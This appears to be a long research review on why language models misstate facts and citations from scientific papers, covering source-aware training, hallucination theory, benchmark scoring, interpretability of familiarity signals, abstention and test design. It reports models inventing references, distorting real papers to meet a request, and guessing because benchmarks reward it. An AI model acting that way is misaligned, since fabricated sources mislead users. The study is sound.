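Models can probably trace conclusions back to a paper more easily than sample sizes, because later papers often state a conclusion and then name its source, as in "Mindfulness training eases exam anxiety" followed by two surnames and a year. Training on such sentences teaches a model to go from a claim to its source, which it needs to do when adding a citation. Few sentences give a sample size and then name its source.

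### From Wikipedia to scientific papers

Calderon and colleagues caution that their results may not apply beyond Wikipedia, and they very likely don't apply to the details of papers. Even a rarely viewed Wikipedia page covers a subject that editors thought worth including, and other websites copy its text, while few texts repeat an ordinary trial's sample size.

Among the smaller models in the same test, Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Leading models may have as much trouble storing the details of obscure papers as small models have storing ordinary Wikipedia facts. If so, errors about those details would usually come from missing storage rather than failed recall, and reasoning would not help.

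In the test by Holtdirk and colleagues, Claude got no effect size right for the 14 papers it claimed to know, but the test can't show whether Claude had never stored the numbers or had stored them and failed to recall them. The prompt included none of the text around the missing numbers, and that text might have helped Claude recall them. A tester could adapt Calderon's encoding task by giving the model the abstract up to the sample size and letting it continue. The tester would have to choose the passage carefully, because if the abstract has already mentioned groups of 71 and 72 students, the model can get the sample size of 143 by adding them.

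### How reasoning helps recall

Reasoning surprisingly helps models answer questions like "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", which need no working out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, and found two mechanisms behind this effect.

Reasoning can improve factual recall partly by giving the model extra computation. When the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash was replaced with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of hard factual questions still rose to 26.2%, from 20.6% without reasoning. Adding more filler helped only up to about 2,000 tokens, after which results on the same questions declined steadily.

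Second, recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning switched off, the model gave a wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. When the researchers switched reasoning off again and gave the model only the facts it had listed, except the one that revealed the answer, it still answered correctly. Filler text of similar length did not help.

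The same mechanism can lead to wrong answers, because the model may invent the related facts. On the hard questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which accounts for some of this difference, but a gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. A model might therefore recall the mindfulness trial better if it first recalls the trial's authors and design correctly.

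Models don't necessarily reason in the way that best helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling models to think step by step helped them answer factual questions, although they don't need this instruction in mathematics. It also found that further training could improve their recall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) is more pessimistic about longer reasoning. The two papers are compatible if some reasoning helps but much more adds little, as in the filler experiment.

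### Whether reasoning improves references

The effect of reasoning on references depends on what the user asks for. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) tested the model without search at low and high reasoning effort. At both levels, GPT-5.5 was given the title, abstract and other details of the same 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. The share of references that could be matched to a bibliographic record rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort, with an increase in every field. The share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%.

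Better recall is only one possible reason for the higher score at high effort. On average, only a third of the references in a low-effort list were verified and also appeared in the high-effort list, so GPT-5.5 chose largely different papers when it reasoned for longer. It may have picked papers that it remembered better, which would raise the score even if its recall of any particular paper did not improve. Summaries of its reasoning mentioned uncertainty and checks of bibliographic details more often at high effort, but within each setting, papers with more of these mentions did not consistently have more verified references.

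Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, found a less welcome effect when the request was hard to satisfy. He asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for famous journal articles on 25 computer science topics where most of the important work appears at conferences. The table compares the results with reasoning on and with it off, or at its minimum for Gemini.

| | GPT-5.2, off | GPT-5.2, on | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, on |
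|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real papers that were not journal articles | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Authenticity score (0 to 2) | 1.48 | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.37 |

Without reasoning, the models mostly listed conference papers that they remembered and ignored the restriction. With reasoning, they followed it more often, but sometimes by changing the facts. In 11% to 13% of the references, they recalled a real conference paper but attributed it to a false journal, and another 11% to 12% were entirely made up. GPT-5.2's overall score still improved slightly with reasoning.

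Niimi's prompt made an honest answer difficult because it required ten articles, with every field filled in and no explanation. A model that could recall only three suitable articles could not report this, and could indicate doubt only through a confidence score.

A much smaller audit, *Configuration over content*, found one fabricated reference among 71 when reasoning was on and 21 among 54 when it was off. Some of the settings also differed in whether the model could search the web, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

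### Why training leaves facts without sources

Lee and colleagues found that models can report a finding without being able to name the paper it came from. Models can also name the wrong paper. *MagTrace* (2026) tested claims about the magnetic order of materials (how the magnetic moments of their atoms align). When a model answered closed-book and cited a real paper with an available abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim in 21 of 122 cases (17%). With a single search, the rate was 5%.

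Ordinary training does little to make a model store the source of a fact. The model can predict "143" after "We recruited" without representing which document it is in. If twenty documents discuss mindfulness and exams, they all adjust the same weights, and no label records which document contributed what. A title at the top of an article helps only if the model links it to sentences several pages later. Later texts by other writers can create such a link by naming the trial and its result together, but only for the facts they repeat.

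A model can also cite the wrong source even when citing correctly seems easy. *Cited but Unused* (2026) gave models passages to cite, after replacing a fact wherever it appeared in them. A model that still gave the original fact had to be answering from memory. The four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters cited a passage for 89% to 100% of such claims, about as often as they did for claims that came from the passages.

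### Training models to remember their sources

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to build the missing link into training. They generated 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four fictional people, and gave every document an identifier such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", made from the people's surnames. Each fact appeared in only one document. Their method had two stages:

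1. They continued the training of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents with the identifiers inserted.
2. They fine-tuned it to answer questions and cite the identifier, using only half of the documents.

They then asked about the other half, so the model had to extend its habit of citing to documents for which it had never seen an example.

The result depended on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model answered most questions but could hardly cite anything from the untrained half. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model had linked the identifier to the document as a whole rather than to single facts. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of source was right for 47.3% of those answers, so it gave both the right answer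 and the right source about 42% of the time.

A single identifier at the end of a document could work if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it. Reciting the text restores the context in which the model learned the identifier, much as Calderon's encoding task restores the context of a fact. The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Repeating facts in other documents improved its answers but not its citations.

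These results are encouraging, but the setup was very simple. The documents were lists of one-sentence facts, and the model could only output identifiers that existed. Documents with more facts were harder for it to cite. Repeating the identifiers also lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved to real documents, including Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, and used their titles as identifiers. Appending the title to the text, which they call passive indexing, had very little effect. Their alternative, active indexing, adds synthetic questions. Some name a document and ask what it says, while others ask about a subject and require an answer that cites the right documents. The table shows the results of a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about scientific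 papers.

| Training | Answer score (out of 100) | Citations to the right paper |
|---|---|---|
| No indexing | 65.9 | 0.6% |
| Passive indexing | 65.7 | 2.4% |
| Active, from source to fact | 65.6 | 23.6% |
| Active, from fact to source | 66.5 | 30.8% |
| Active, both directions | 66.6 | 32.6% |

Citations improved more than thirteenfold over passive indexing, while the answers barely changed. This is the clearest evidence that a model can know a fact without knowing its source. The advantage of training from fact to source is also consistent with the reversal curse, since a citation usually follows the claim it supports.

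Another of their experiments, on invented documents, shows that a model can memorise a source and still fail to cite it. After repeated passive training, a model could name 74.6% of the documents when it saw their full text, but only 6.0% when it saw a question and its own answer. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%. The model may have guessed some titles because they resembled the answer, but it still cited correctly about 40% of the time when many other titles were a closer match.

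Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, which scored 93 for its answers about scientific papers and 0 for its citations. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4.1 in two ways. The smaller models could choose only from a list of real titles, while GPT-4.1 had to produce a title without one. A citation also counted only if it matched the one paper the question was based on, even if another paper supported the answer equally well.

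### Human source memory

People also remember facts but forget where they came from. Psychologists distinguish remembering that one has encountered something (item memory) from remembering where, when and how (source memory). A student may remember that mindfulness helps with exam nerves but credit a lecture instead of the podcast where they heard it. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) summarises the standard account, in which people infer the source from qualities of the memory itself, such as sights and sounds, time and place, emotions, and traces of their own thinking. Their confidence in these judgements is only weakly related to their accuracy.

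The errors look alike, but the student can examine her memory of the event. She can try to recall the lecturer's voice or the room, and notice that neither fits. Ordinary training changes a language model's weights but leaves it no comparable record of processing a document.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested source monitoring within a conversation by asking models whether a word came from an outside source or from their own output. The models almost always identified their own words, because those words were still in context when the models were asked. Most of their mistakes with outside words came after they had failed to reproduce the word correctly.

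## Why a model answers when it does not remember

A model that does not remember how many students took part in the mindfulness trial could say so. If it answers "120" instead, the missing memory explains why the number is wrong, but not why the model gave one. Researchers have proposed three compatible explanations. First, learning to predict text makes a model produce plausible statements whether or not it has seen them before. Second, most tests of language models reward guessing. Third, in some models, a familiar name seems to switch off a tendency to decline to answer.

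### Facts that appear once in the training data

When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, ran as a plain text predictor, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, chose the name because it was unfamiliar to the model. Text that begins this way almost always continues with a sport, so naming one is a good prediction even without any information about Batkin.

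Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that predicting text well can require a model to produce false statements at some minimum rate. Their result applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it produces with a given probability occur about that often, on average, in real text. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes it towards calibration because correcting miscalibrated probabilities would improve its predictions.

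Applied to sample sizes, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that 30% of the statements about sample sizes in the training data concern trials whose size appears there only once.
2. A fact that appears once could easily not have appeared at all, so the share of such facts indicates how much the data missed. By this reasoning, the Good–Turing estimate, about 30% of the statements about sample sizes in new text will be absent from the training data.
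3. A calibrated model therefore has to give about 30% of its probability to statements it has never seen.
4. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Nearly all of that 30% goes to falsehoods.

In full, the bound states that with 99% probability

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (F/H) − 7/√n.

F is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, H is the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The last term is negligible for a large training set, but the third is not always small. If a trial could have any of 500 sample sizes, F/H is 1/499 and the third term is about 0.6. The bound then gives no information about a model that has seen 30% of its facts only once.

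Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) closed this gap in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a version that covers questions and allows "I don't know" as an answer. Its corresponding term is 2/499, or 0.4 percentage points. Their proof relies on the idea that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any language model can be used as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. When there are many possible errors, a calibrated model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. For a birthday that never appears in the training data, the classifier can do no better than chance and is wrong half the time, so nearly every birthday the model produces is wrong.

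### What the bound leaves out

Both papers assume that the training data contains no errors, so their result shows that false statements arise even from perfect data. They also assume that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Sample sizes only partly fit this second assumption, because a trial is more likely to have 120 participants than 143. An informed guess therefore does somewhat better than the theory allows.

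The size of the bound is less certain than its existence. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must produce some falsehoods from the claim that it does so at roughly the rate of missing facts. The second claim needs the stronger assumption that all unseen facts are equally probable on average. Without that assumption, the error term grows with the training data until the bound no longer rules anything out. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in practice and found that the coefficients varied widely with the model and the data. They therefore treat the relationship as qualitative, and the share of facts seen once can't reliably forecast a chatbot's error rate.

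Kalai and Vempala also point out that their theorem does not explain invented references, the best-known kind of hallucination. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional websites and in several indexes. Most titles therefore appear more than once in the training data, so the statistics do not force a model to invent new ones. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a cause, though the evidence points more to interference between similar papers than to a shortage of storage space.

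The same limit applies to the mindfulness trial if its sample size appears five times in the training data. An ideal learner would retain a number it had seen five times, but Chang and colleagues observed that real models forget between exposures, which the bound does not account for.

The bound applies to pretrained models, but people mostly use models that have also had post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a program that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would predict text poorly. The tendency to guess comes from pretraining, but developers could remove it with further training.

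### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have not done so because the tests they compete on reward guessing. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 1,000 questions about sample sizes it does not remember, a model that guesses with a 2% chance of being right will score about 20, while one that always declines will score 0.

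A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and declining earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c.

Answering is better than declining when this is above zero, or equivalently when p/(1 − p) > c. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the tester sets c = t/(1 − t). The condition becomes p/(1 − p) > t/(1 − t), which holds exactly when p > t.

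The table applies the rule to two questions about the mindfulness trial. The model is 80% confident that the training reduced anxiety, but only 2% confident in its guess at the sample size.

| Threshold t | Penalty c | Expected score, direction | Expected score, sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.96 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | −2.92 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | −8.80 |

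At t = 0.75, the model should state the direction and decline to give the sample size. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. The paper proposes that the benchmarks' instructions state the penalty for a wrong answer and how confident a model should be before answering. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model does best when the penalty is high and a bolder one when it is low. Stating the threshold lets a single model adapt to every penalty, and testers can check whether it does.

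A model may still guess when it is allowed to decline. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. When they asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, none gave the right title or year. One correctly named Carnegie Mellon as the university, while the other two named Harvard and MIT.

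### Objections to the incentive account

The derivation shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not that benchmark scores caused any actual model to guess. Kalai and colleagues offer no experiment in which developers changed the scoring and then measured how often the resulting model declined to answer. Their argument assumes, plausibly, that developers optimise for leaderboards.

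In the table, guessing the direction of an effect is worth 0.80 points under ordinary marking, while guessing a sample size is worth only 0.02. This raises a further difficulty, because if models guessed only for the reward, they would have the least incentive to guess the details they most often get wrong. A likely reply is that the habit spreads, so a model that learns to answer every question because guessing often earns points may keep answering even when a guess is very unlikely to be right.

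Search lets a model look up a trial instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary marking still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. They also doubt that new hallucination benchmarks will help much, since a developer would weigh a better score on one of them against worse scores on many others.

Rewarding attempts also makes sense for some tasks. Artificial Analysis (2025), which tests models independently, argues that models should never make up facts but that an attempt that might fail is often useful in programming. A wrong sample size in a manuscript is easier to miss than a wrong program, which usually fails when someone runs it.

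The scoring rule also works only if a model has a usable estimate of its own confidence. Without one, no penalty could teach it to decline for the right trials. Research on models' internals suggests that many have at least a crude estimate, in the form of a signal for familiar names.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues looked for this signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more interpretable replacement for part of the network, using "features" that each respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. They traced how these features influenced one another and the answer, then strengthened or suppressed features in the original model to check whether its behaviour changed as predicted.

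In the chat format, the model declined to name Michael Batkin's sport. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user addresses the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

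The interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport.

The same mechanism can produce a false citation. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model answered that it could not confidently name a paper.

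Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. The model probably recognised the name, which weakened the default refusal, but could not recall a paper to go with it. The same mismatch appears in a model's output when it claims to know a study but cannot report its contents.

The evidence is limited to a few selected cases in one small model, and the researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They had to change the features far beyond their original strength to get interesting effects. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

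### Known and unknown entities in Gemma and Llama

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had earlier found similar features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active almost only for one group or the other.

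The best features worked for all four kinds of entity and lay in the middle layers. They were sensitive to small changes in a name. The "known" feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" features were also more active for the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff.

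The researchers then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities of each kind. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline almost every time. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often and, in one example, invent an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

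Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before chat training, yet changing them altered the chat model's refusals. This suggests that post-training connected an existing signal to refusal instead of creating a new one. The signal may also influence recall, because strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced attention to the name in the later parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about it.

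The researchers also asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew each entity. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and changing the features shifted its answers only slightly. A model can therefore answer "yes" even when its internal features mark the entity as unknown.

A model can make fewer errors about well-known subjects, while a larger share of those errors draw on real associations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted the answers of Llama 3 8B by the popularity of their subject. For the least popular subjects, 95% of answers were wrong, and almost none of those errors drew on anything the model associated with the subject. For the most popular, 48% were wrong, and nearly a third of those errors drew on a real association, much as Claude linked Karpathy to a famous paper on deep learning.

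*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) provides further evidence that fame does not simply make errors more likely. In its questions about scientists, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous. For one Claude setting, the error rate fell from 34% to 17%. Perhaps the models knew enough about the famous scientist to rule them out. Recognition seems most likely to cause errors when the model knows the name but little about what the user is asking.

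### Whether models normally use the signal

Forcing a feature to an extreme value can change a model's behaviour even if the model does not normally rely on that feature. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested Ferrando's features for this problem. They reproduced the original effect in Gemma 2 2B, where strengthening the "unknown" feature raised abstention on unknown entities from 33% to 79%. But when they set the feature to a high but naturally occurring value, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

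They also swapped values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. If a feature carries the model's decision, copying its value from an "unknown" question into a "known" one should make the model decline more often, and the reverse should make it decline less. The table shows how much of the natural difference in declining each swap accounted for. The "broad direction" is the average difference between the model's internal states for known and unknown entities, which captures more than a single feature.

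| Signal | Copying "unknown" into known | Copying "known" into unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| "Known" feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Broad direction, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Broad direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four effects for single features was distinguishable from zero. The broad direction had more effect, but the pattern differed between the two models. In Llama, adding the signal was nearly enough to produce the usual abstention, while removing it had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the network compensated. In Gemma, removing it mattered more than adding it. Familiarity probably influences whether these models decline, but the features that Ferrando and colleagues identified account for little of that influence. The large interventions in Claude 3.5 Haiku are open to the same doubt until someone repeats them with natural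 values.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found that in newer models a familiarity signal does not guarantee that the model will decline to answer. He measured the internal states of 12 models from four families as they processed questions about real and invented Polish people and places. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier applied to these states ranked a real entity above an invented one 86% to 93% of the time, before the model began its answer. Some of this may reflect the spelling of the names, since a program given only letter sequences reached up to 79%.

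Only Google's Gemma 4 declined to answer. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each gave 1,600 answers, 400 of them about invented entities, and never refused. Qwen3 14B was usually wrong even about the most popular entities.

Brzezinka could raise or lower Gemma 4 12B's rate of abstention by shifting the model's internal state along a "familiarity" axis. Refusals rose from 24% to 100% for well-known athletes and fell from 73% to zero for obscure and invented ones, for whom the model made up fluent biographies. Random changes of the same size produced gibberish. Like Ferrando's original experiment, this shows that the signal can control abstention, but not that it does so in ordinary use, as Brzezinka acknowledges. The test also covered only 42 athletes in each group.

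*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split among models asked to describe people. One group often answered "unknown", while another always produced a confident biography. These differences are hard to explain by pretraining alone, since all language models learn to predict text. The Polish results suggest that models that never decline may also have the relevant signal, but that post-training did not teach them to act on it.

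### How often current models decline

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* measures how often models guess at facts they can't recall. It contains 6,000 questions in six domains, which a language model generated from academic and industry sources. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and declining to answer scores 0. The resulting index runs from −100 to 100. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, this penalty of 1 means that a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident.

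When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. By the time of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the best score was 44.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model guessed at among those it did not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is therefore about 15 times that of Gemini 4 Argon. Developers facing the same leaderboards have made very different choices, so right-or-wrong marking does not force a model to guess.

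A model can have a low rate without having much knowledge. In Artificial Analysis' results from the GPT-6 Astra period, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly and had an index of 43. The difference implies that it got about 24% of all questions wrong, or nearly three quarters of those it did not get right. Its index was high despite this guessing because it answered so many questions correctly.

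The rate also depends on what users ask. *AA-Omniscience* does not test recall of named studies, and a model may be more cautious about papers than about other facts.

### What abstention training achieves and what it costs

Ferrando and colleagues note that the developers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 trained both to decline questions that they lacked the knowledge to answer. Across matched questions, Che and Li found that Gemma 2 2B declined 28 percentage points more often for unknown entities than for known ones, and Llama 3.1 8B 45 points more often. But in the larger set of questions about unknown entities, Gemma still answered two thirds, although it had failed every factual test about those entities.

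Gemma 4 12B declined more often in Brzezinka's test, but not very selectively. It refused 62% of the time for invented entities and 44% for real ones. The kind of entity mattered more than whether it existed. The model refused 52% to 64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians, but 3% for real cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a policy of caution about biographies. Training a model to decline questions about obscure people may therefore do little to make it decline questions about obscure trials.

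Most of these refusals were probably worthwhile. When Gemma 4 did answer questions about real entities, it was wrong about 90% of the time. At that error rate, answering the 533 questions about real entities that it declined would have produced about 53 correct answers and 480 wrong ones. This estimate is rough because the declined questions were mostly about people, while the answered ones included nearly all the cities. Declining probably meant withholding a correct answer more often when the subject was famous. In the steering experiment, the same model declined to describe 24% of the well-known athletes before Brzezinka changed anything.

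How many correct answers a model loses depends on how confident it was in the answers it withholds. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is asked 1,000 questions about published studies. It is 90% confident in 400 of its answers, 60% confident in 300 and 2% confident in the remaining 300.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 546 | 454 | 0 | 0 |
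| Answer above 50% confidence | 540 | 160 | 300 | 6 |
| Answer above 75% confidence | 360 | 40 | 600 | 186 |

Declining the 300 hardest questions prevents 294 errors and loses six correct answers. Raising the threshold to 75% prevents another 120 errors but loses 180 correct answers. Abstaining therefore loses few correct answers when the model has forgotten exact sample sizes and test statistics, since a guess would almost never be right. It loses more when the question is about conclusions, which models can often guess. A real model's confidence is less accurate than this, so it would withhold more correct answers to prevent the same number of errors.

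A less precise answer can still be useful. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful response that meets a required level of confidence. A model that cannot recall the mindfulness trial's sample size might be 80% confident that it lies between 40 and 250. If the required confidence is 75%, the model could give that range and say that it does not remember the exact number.

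## Testing whether a model remembers a source

A model that gives a mindfulness trial's sample size as 143 may have remembered the number or guessed it, and the answer looks the same either way. A closed-book test can distinguish memory from guessing only if a model with no memory of the trial would almost certainly fail. The tester therefore needs a question whose answer is hard to guess and easy to check. The tester also needs controls, which are papers the model cannot remember, so any apparent success on them must come from something other than memory.

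### How much one answer proves

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model remembers the trial. A model that remembers it would report the direction of the effect correctly 95% of the time and the exact sample size 60% of the time. A model that doesn't remember it would get the direction right 80% of the time and the sample size 0.5% of the time.

After a correct direction, the probability that the model remembers the trial is

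0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34.

After a correct sample size, it is

0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.005) ≈ 0.98.

After a wrong sample size, it is

0.30 × 0.40 / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.995) ≈ 0.15.

A right sample size is much stronger evidence for memory than a wrong one is against it. A right sample size is 120 times as likely if the model remembers the trial as if it doesn't, because guessing almost never produces it. A wrong one is only 2.5 times as likely without memory as with it, because models that remember a trial often forget its numbers. Getting the direction of the result wrong is stronger evidence against memory than getting the sample size wrong. It lowers the probability that the model remembers the trial to about 10%, because a model that remembers it would seldom get the direction wrong.

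A correct sample size shows only that some text containing the number was in the training data. Most abstracts report the sample size, so "143" is at most evidence that the model was trained on the abstract, and the number could also have come from a press report or a later review. To test whether a model remembers the body of the article, a tester has to ask for something the abstract leaves out, such as how many students dropped out before the final questionnaire, though a meta-analysis may report that number too.

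### Detail questions

In a basic test, the tester chooses some details from a paper, asks the model for each one in a new conversation with search switched off, and marks the answers against the text. The tester can avoid most problems by setting the marking rules beforehand.

A trial may have enrolled 143 students and analysed 131, so a question about its sample size has to specify which number to give. The tester also has to decide whether to accept near misses. Accepting any answer within 10 of 143 means accepting 21 numbers instead of one. If each is as likely a guess as 143, the chance of guessing an accepted answer rises from 0.5% to about 10%, and a "correct" answer raises the probability that the model remembers the number only to about 71%. When an answer combines several facts, a model can remember one of them and still fail. For example, the effect sizes that Holtdirk and colleagues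 scored depend on both a test statistic and a sample size.

The tester also has to decide whether the model may decline to answer. Forcing a guess can reveal a weak memory that the test would miss if the model declined, but it doesn't measure how often the model confabulates when it can say it doesn't know. To measure both, the tester should ask both ways and report the results separately.

### Invented papers and recent papers as controls

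An invented control is a plausible source that the tester made up. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether it recognizes the source is wrong, so the share of "yes" answers across a set of invented controls measures how often this happens without any memory.

Suppose a model claims to know 40% of a set of real trials and 25% of a set of invented ones. Assume that it claims to know every trial it remembers, and that it claims to know the remaining real trials as often as the invented ones. The share it remembers, r, then satisfies

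r + (1 − r) × 0.25 = 0.40,

which gives r = 0.20. Half of its claims to know real trials come from memory and half do not. The estimate will be too high if real titles sound more familiar than invented ones, so the inventions have to be convincing.

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, collected convincing fake titles from the models themselves. They asked six models for five reference titles on each of 200 computer science topics and looked up every title with an exact-phrase web search. GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles, and the worst model, Llama 2 13B, invented 77%. Four experts each checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand and agreed with the search on at least 99. Many of the fake titles combined two real ones, which makes them harder to dismiss than most titles a tester would think up.

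An invented control also has to be absent from the training data, and this is easy to get wrong. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, changed a word in each of twelve famous lines to create sentences that were meant to be new, but a search of the training data found two of them.

Papers published after the training cutoff avoid the problem of plausibility because they are real. They are also useful for detail questions because the tester can check the answers, whereas an invented trial has no true sample size. Such controls can reveal false claims of memory. In the *PaperScorer* test, GPT-5.5 claimed to remember conference decisions made after its cutoff. But the training data may still include details of a paper published after the cutoff. A trial published in 2026, for example, may have had a preprint in 2024 or an entry in a trial registry that gave its planned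 sample size.

Recent papers also differ from older ones in subject and vocabulary, and these differences can appear within weeks. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compared preprints from February and March 2023. The March preprints were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a command from the paper template of a conference whose submission deadline also fell in March. A model might therefore decline to answer about a recent paper because its topic is new, but answer confidently about an older one that it knows equally little about. Recent and invented papers have different weaknesses as test items, so a careful test includes both.

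### Asking again and asking indirectly

Agrawal and colleagues check references the way detectives interview witnesses, separately and with open questions. People who are making up a story seldom invent the same details. The indirect question they use is who wrote a paper, whereas a direct question would be whether it exists. They put the indirect question to a model three times in separate sessions, and the same model then estimates how far the lists of authors overlap. If the model remembers the paper, the lists should agree. When asked repeatedly about "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one model named two entirely different groups of researchers.

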